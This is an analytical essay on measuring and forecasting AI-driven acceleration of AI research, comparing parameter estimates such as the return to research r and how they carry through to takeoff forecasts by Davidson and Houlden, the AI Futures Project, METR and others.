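Data on total spending would also help, but economists have no suitable price index for AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't. If a laboratory's spending triples in a year when compute, two thirds of its budget, becomes 30% cheaper and pay rises by 10%, its research effort grows about 3.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask laboratories to publish their own price index alongside total spending.

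None of these items would solve the simultaneity problem, because a laboratory's accounts record only what it chose to spend. The items also would not separate the laboratory's discoveries from those of its rivals.

Anthropic has supplied part of the third item. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the measure behind the 26% figure for AI-led research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The figure doesn't measure AI's share of advances, because AI could lead a quarter of the work and contribute none of the important ideas, or lead much less and contribute most of them. Anthropic also published how it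 divides its compute, but only for one week in July, which isn't enough to calculate how fast any part is growing.

Measuring advances directly would require someone to judge research decisions, and the choice of decisions can determine the result. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model beat the human choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Because both sets were selected by how well the researcher had done, neither figure shows how often the models would improve on a typical research decision.

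More access to labs' internal evidence may not be enough. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on such evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative from the published version, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it. This ambiguity is a good argument for experiments, which can rule out some interpretations in advance.

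### Local effects and diminishing returns

A trial inside one company would last a few months, but r depends on whether ideas become harder to find over years. Stopping the NanoGPT experiment early would have shown only the agent's easy improvements. The effects on single teams also may not add up to the effect on all teams together, because doubling one team's staff might help it a good deal, while doubling every team's would lead to more duplicated work.

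The best reply is that a trial doesn't need to measure β, because β can be calculated from historical data once a and c are known. In the earlier worked example, steady growth requires 0.5a + 1.0c to equal 1.1β, where 1.1 is the growth rate of software. If trials find that a and c are both 0.3, then β is 0.41 and r is 0.73. An error of 0.1 in a would change r to 0.55 or 0.88, which is still below 1, whereas the historical data alone could not have ruled out an r of 1.

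This also partly solves the duplication problem, because r depends only on the ratio of a to c. If duplication across teams made both exponents half as large for the laboratory as for a single team, β would also be half as large, and r would stay the same. An error that affects labor and compute differently would still change the estimate of r.

The rate of software improvement then becomes the larger uncertainty. With the same a and c, r is about 0.5 if software improves 2.1-fold a year and about 1.5 if it improves tenfold. Rerunning old algorithms at large scale might therefore narrow the range for r more than a trial of AI researchers would.

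Old code could provide a separate estimate of β. A laboratory could start the same agent, with the same budget, from several points in the history of its training code and compare how quickly it finds improvements. About five doublings separate the first NanoGPT record from the latest, so an agent should progress 42% as fast from the latest record as from the first if β is 0.25, and 18% as fast if β is 0.5. An agent that has read about later discoveries would find them too easily from an early starting point, which would bias the estimate of β upward.

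Neither method can show what happens once AI does nearly all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the response of research effort to better AI will keep changing, and argue for measuring it continually. A laboratory could repeat a trial with each new model. It might then detect rising returns while estimates based on historical growth rates still gave the old value.

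## How uncertain parameters carry through to takeoff forecasts

A takeoff forecast is an estimate of how fast AI would improve once it does most of its own research. Davidson and Houlden build theirs around r, starting from the value of about 1.4 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for computer vision. That value describes human researchers whose compute grew every year, so Davidson and Houlden make five adjustments to get a value for AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips.

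| Reason for adjusting r | Calculation | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Methods applied after pretraining improve too | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgment |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgment |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two estimates of progress in image recognition |
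| Easy ideas run out before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 | A guess about the limits of software |

The final r of 1.2 is close to the initial 1.4 only because two large adjustments, multiplying by 2.9 and dividing by 3.4, nearly cancel. A modest change to either number would move r across 1.

To adjust for capabilities, Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings of the AI workforce would be worth as much as one doubling of training efficiency. They settle on 2, since small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 instead would make the final r 1.0, and using 2.5 would make it 1.5.

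The hardware adjustment also rests on data. Efficiency in image recognition doubled every nine months by Epoch AI's estimate, but only every 16 months when OpenAI tracked the compute needed for one fixed level of performance. Davidson and Houlden use the slower rate because researchers with growing clusters keep reaching new scales, where nobody has yet picked out the easy improvements. Without this adjustment r would end at 2.1. (They note that the slower rate doesn't quite describe fixed hardware either, since the compute needed for a fixed performance shrinks over time.)

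The adjustment for experiments is the most debatable. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter, arguing that growing compute never allowed more experiments at the scale of the leading models, because those models grew too. Yet if research compute had grown as fast as staff, the equal weights in their equation would require halving r. The final r would then be 0.8, and progress would slow after automation instead of speeding up.

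For the last adjustment, they assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits, that r falls evenly to zero on the way there, and that researchers will use up three of the ten by 2030. If the limits were 20 orders of magnitude away, r would end at about 1.4.

Davidson and Houlden also try a simpler calculation that counts only reductions in the cost of running models, and get an r between 1 and 2. This somewhat supports the way they convert capabilities into extra workers, but the calculation starts from the same 1.4, so it provides no new evidence about that value.

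### What a wider range does to the forecast

Davidson and Houlden allow r to differ from 1.2 by up to a factor of three in either direction, from 0.4 to 3.6. They use a log-uniform distribution, which makes every doubling within the range equally likely, so r is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. The chance that r exceeds 1 is log(3.6)/log(9), or 58%.

A threefold margin leaves little room for error in the adjustments. The 90% interval for computer vision already ran from 0.82 to 2.42 before any adjustments. If errors in the five adjustments are independent, the range is wide enough only if each adjustment is typically off by about a quarter or less. Cutting r by a half rather than a quarter for fixed compute would be a bigger change than that.

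In the first three rows of the table, the median is 1.2 and only the width of the range varies. In the last two, the threefold margin stays the same and the median changes to 0.8 with the larger compute adjustment and to 2.1 with no hardware adjustment.

| Median r | Range | Chance r is below 0.5 | Chance r is above 1 | Chance r is above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 0% | 72% | 0% |
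| 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 10% | 58% | 27% |
| 1.2 | 0.12 to 12 | 31% | 54% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 0.27 to 2.4 | 29% | 40% | 8% |
| 2.1 | 0.7 to 6.3 | 0% | 84% | 52% |

Widening the margin from threefold to tenfold lowers the chance of acceleration by only four percentage points, but it triples the chance that r is below 0.5, in which case progress would fade quickly. It also raises the chance that r is above 2 by almost half. Someone who thinks the evidence for r is nearly worthless should therefore expect extreme outcomes in both directions more often than Davidson and Houlden do, but should still put the chance of acceleration at about a half.

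The 58% is therefore weak evidence that acceleration is likely. As the range widens, the chance of acceleration approaches 50% whatever the median, so a forecaster with almost no information would also report a figure a little above half. Changing a single judgment about compute or hardware affects the chance much more than widening the range does.

### From r to years of progress

To turn r into a forecast, Davidson and Houlden simulate progress after AI has multiplied research labor 900-fold. They draw random values for r, the initial speed-up from this automation, the penalty for parallel work, and the distance to the limits of software. They measure the results in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. Since they attribute half of recent progress to compute, which they hold fixed in the simulation, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

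They estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. The table compares their unrounded results with a much simpler calculation in which r is exactly 1, software has no limits, and only the initial speed-up varies.

| Outcome | Simulations | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
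| 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same with and without acceleration. This is partly a coincidence, because simulations with a high r gain about as much as those with a low r lose. But it means the headline forecast depends at least as much on the initial speed-up as on r, even though people have argued far more about r. r has the clearest effect over four months, where allowing it to vary doubles the chance of three years' progress and makes ten years' progress possible.

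Davidson and Houlden assume an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers asked directly about this kind of automation gave an average equivalent to a tenfold speed-up of software. Their estimates of the separate sources of the gain added up to the equivalent of a 28-fold speed-up. Interviews for *AI 2027* led to an estimate of 21-fold, and Davidson and Houlden's own production function gives 15-fold. They set their median below all four estimates because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easier improvements already. None of these figures comes from observing a laboratory with abundant AI labor, because no such laboratory existed when they wrote.

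The ten-year result also depends on software having a lot of room to improve. Davidson and Houlden estimate that learning over a human lifetime takes about 10^24 operations and assume 10^28 for training the first AI that can automate research, which leaves a gap of four orders of magnitude. They list ways to improve on human learning, such as better data and fewer physical constraints, and estimate that these could add another 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They reduce the upper figure to 10 because some gains may overlap. They describe much of this as guesswork.

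One of their variants shows where a higher r matters. In it, AI takes over research gradually, so they skip the last adjustment and use a median r of 1.7. The chance that r exceeds 1 rises from 58% to 74%. The chance of three years' progress within a year rises only from 56% to 59%, while the chance of ten years' progress rises from 17% to 32%. (The variant also starts further from the limits of software, which accounts for some of the increase.)

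### One parameter and 21 years

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the *AI 2027* team, takes a different approach. It treats coding separately from research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. To estimate when coding will be automated, it extends METR's trend in task time horizons until it reaches a length the team thinks would let AI replace a company's programmers.

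In METR's note on a simpler alternative, Kwa counts 33 parameters in this model and points out that changing one of them can move the forecast date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last.

Small differences between successive doubling times compound. Suppose the horizon has to double 15 times and the first doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, the total is five years. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the total is 2.6 years, and if each takes 10% more, it is 10.6 years.

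A theoretical argument supports doublings that get easier. If AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, the time horizon has to become infinite at some point, and a steady exponential never does. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, accepts this argument but also reports results for steady doublings. At the original rate, his date for automated coding is five years later, in 2034. At the faster rate seen since 2024, it is 2030.

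The faster rate could be the start of an accelerating curve or a temporary result of scaling up reinforcement learning. Kokotajlo leans toward the second explanation, because progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time and there was no theoretical reason to expect it to accelerate. More years of data would help distinguish the two, but METR may be unable to provide them, since longer tasks cost more to build and time.

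The forecasters ask whether, after full automation, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research quicker than the last. In their median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, and doublings get quicker in 38% of simulations. Under Davidson and Houlden's range for r, acceleration has a 58% chance. The two conditions differ somewhat, but the medians fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and neither group has data that could settle the disagreement.

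The forecasters criticize Davidson and Houlden for making ad hoc adjustments to r, and say their own model already includes most of these adjustments. Building an adjustment into a model makes it easier to inspect and vary. But someone still has to choose its size, and the forecasters acknowledge that only some of their parameter values are based on data.

With median parameters, the earlier *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder, a similar milestone, in January 2027. The new model predicted it in December 2031. About two of the five years came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Those estimates fell partly because the old model had in effect set β to zero, so an AI that doubled research effort would have doubled the rate of software progress forever. The forecasters had not realized they were assuming this. Adding compute for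 experiments, which the old model left out, accounted for about another year.

### Revisions during 2026

Over the following months the forecast dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened the assumed doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the horizon that automated coding requires from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone moves the date about six months earlier.

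In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that disagreement about the shape of the time-horizon trend could lead to very different forecasts. They added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and automated coding at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months. If current uplift were only 1.2, it would take 33 months. Even at 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, it would take 44 months. A large error in the starting point therefore moves the date by less than two years, compared with 21 years for the worst parameter in the original method.

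The doubling time matters more, since the wait is proportional to it. Surveys of Anthropic's employees imply a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly because other researchers he respects think growth has been slower.

The group also tried extrapolating the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods gave similar dates for automated coding. Kokotajlo takes the agreement as a reason for more confidence. But the same few people chose the parameters for every method, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. The agreement would be more convincing if different people had independently chosen the parameters for each method.

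### Eight parameters and growing compute

Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, has only eight parameters. In the notation used for the AI equation, it is

g_S = [L/(1 − f)]^a · C^c · S^(−β)

Here f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the rest, so automating half the tasks doubles effective labor, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. As software and compute improve, f follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it, which is a deliberately cautious assumption.

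In Kwa's median result, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032. This date depends heavily on two parameters, β and how much AI must improve before it can automate more tasks. If staff double and compute grows 2.6-fold each year, and the two exponents have middling values, software growth without further automation settles at about 5-fold a year when β is 0.5 and 2.2-fold when β is 1. For the second parameter, Kwa assumes that going from 50% to 73% automation takes an efficiency gain of between 4.5-fold and 67-fold.

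Neither parameter can delay the date indefinitely. With β at 0.9, the median moves only to 2034, and it would pass 2036 only if β were high and automation were also slow. A higher β only delays the date in this model because growing compute keeps improving software, whereas in Davidson and Houlden's model it can turn acceleration into slowdown.

Labor's share of the combined exponent has little effect on how much research output grows. Suppose that, roughly as in Kwa's inputs for 2026 to 2032, effective labor grows 600-fold, compute grows 140-fold, and the two exponents sum to 0.9. The table shows the factor by which research output grows at each end of Kwa's range for labor's share, and what that factor would be if compute did not grow.

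| Labor's share | Compute grows 140-fold | Compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100× | 2× |
| 35% | 135× | 7.5× |

Disagreement about labor's share has little effect on the result when both labor and compute are growing, because a lower weight on labor means a higher weight on compute, and the two changes nearly cancel. If compute is fixed, the same disagreement changes the result almost fourfold.

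Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and treats it as a forecast of when automation arrives, not of how fast progress would be afterwards. The model can't be tested on earlier years because AI automated so little research before 2025. Kwa nevertheless argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. This prediction holds under large changes to the parameters, but all the simulations assume that compute grows quickly until 2029 and more slowly for decades afterwards.

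### Substitution when compute is fixed

Forecasts that hold compute fixed are also far more sensitive to σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Davidson and Houlden set σ to 1, and the 15-fold initial speed-up from their production function depends on that choice. The table shows the speed-up for lower values of σ, keeping their equal weights and their penalty for parallel work. The last column shows the overall AI progress that would result from one year at that pace.

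| σ | Initial speed-up | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15× | 7.6 |
| 0.87 | 9× | 4.4 |
| 0.7 | 4× | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2× | 1.0 |

When σ is 0.87, the central value in the AI Futures Model, the speed-up is close to the median of 8 that Davidson and Houlden use in their simulations. When σ is 0.7, the estimate for American manufacturing, the first year brings less than three years' progress unless software accelerates considerably afterwards. Such acceleration is unlikely because a σ below 1 also lowers r as labor grows. Uncertainty about whether σ is 0.7 or 1 therefore leaves a forecaster unsure whether automation would bring two years of progress or almost eight.

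Holding compute fixed is still useful because it isolates the feedback from software alone. Davidson and Houlden consider it a conservative assumption, since compute will probably keep growing while AI takes over research. But the assumption makes the forecast depend heavily on a parameter for which the evidence is especially poor. Letting compute grow reduces that dependence but requires a forecast of chip production and investment.

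### A threshold of 15% per index point

Cunningham and colleagues calibrate a condition for acceleration instead of forecasting a date. The condition depends on the total elasticity of algorithmic progress, which is the percentage increase in yearly algorithmic improvement when algorithms are 1% better, counting every way that better algorithms affect further improvement. If this elasticity exceeds 1, yearly improvement grows faster than the level of the algorithms, so their growth rate rises even if human labor and compute stay constant.

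In the basic model, better algorithms affect further algorithmic progress in two ways. They directly make further improvements easier or harder to find, with an elasticity of 1 − β. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. If β is 0.4, the direct effect contributes 0.6, so the effect through AI has to contribute more than 0.4 for the total to exceed 1.

To use the available data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product:

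return to research · gain in research effort per index point · 6.5 > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index gains 6.5 points when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, effort rises by 1%. With the return to research set at 1, that is just enough to make algorithms another 1% more efficient. Above 15% per point, each round of improvement would produce a larger one.

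Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain per point by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI now makes Anthropic's engineers four times as productive, their productivity has risen about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

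The threshold depends on the return to research, which depends on the estimate of software growth. If research effort triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the range of published estimates gives the following thresholds.

| Software growth per year | Gain in effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5× | 42% |
| 2.1× | 23% |
| 3× | 15% |
| 3.5× | 13% |
| 10× | 7% |

In the last row, 9% is already enough. So the conclusion that AI progress is not self-sustaining holds only if software grew less than about sixfold a year, and one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is well above that.

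The 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on employees' own reports, and an uplift of 2 would give only 4% per point. Productivity on engineering tasks also overstates the effect on research effort, because much of that effort is compute. But the gain per point appears to have risen over time. According to AI Futures Project, surveys of Anthropic's staff put coding uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and at 4 about seven months later. If the index grew at 15 points a year over that period, the gain was about 13% per point. The surveys covered different groups of employees, so the comparison is weak, but it is a good reason not to treat 9% as the current value.

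Even a total elasticity above 1 would not guarantee a long acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI improves only some of the algorithms that training requires. Suppose two kinds of algorithm each account for half of the compute needed for training, and AI improves only one. Doubling the efficiency of that kind cuts the total by a quarter, and doubling it again cuts what remains by a sixth, but no number of doublings can bring the total below half of its original level. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other kind too.

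AI might also improve rapidly at optimizing algorithms without getting much better at the rest of the economy's work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, because a computer can check whether an algorithm has improved. The calibration, however, leaves out the revenue from better AI that would pay for chips and data. Including it would make the condition easier to meet but would require five more elasticities, several of which have little direct evidence.

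### The forecasts meet new evidence

In November 2026, forecasters got an unusually direct check on their models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model.

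All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's whole research staff, in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A single report, along with other evidence, had moved the forecast by more than a year.

One method Lifland and colleagues use keeps the old parameter ranges and discards every simulation that doesn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up. The remaining simulations have a median date of February 2027. This is a reasonable way to learn from new data, but those simulations use parameter values that the forecasters had considered very unlikely, so the result depends on how they set the extremes of their ranges. When they also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date is later. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They have not been able to determine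 why the model was wrong.

METR's estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the underlying measure, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration on a log scale, an overall speedup of 2 implies a factor of about 1.7 from AI, while 1.4 implies about 1.3, which would have been much less surprising under the model.

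Comparing the new figure with the 15% threshold also requires several assumptions. Suppose compute still contributes as much as it did when it accounted for half of progress. A 1.7-fold speed-up overall then requires software to improve 2.4 times as fast. If the pace of software progress rises with research effort to the power of 0.6, AI must have increased effort 4.3-fold. Spread over a year in which the index gained about 15 points, this is roughly 10% per point. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and the same calculation gives about 4% per point at the low end and 15% at the high end.

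Neither figure constrains β much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR as having seen no strong diminishing returns so far. But a year of faster progress is a short time for them to appear, particularly at a company that is still adding chips and staff.

More data may not make the forecasts more precise. When a reader asked whether another year of evidence would reduce the uncertainty about when coding will be automated, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily increase. If progress were slower than expected, the likely dates would move into a period when compute and staff grow more slowly, and a small difference in a parameter would then change the forecast date by many more years.
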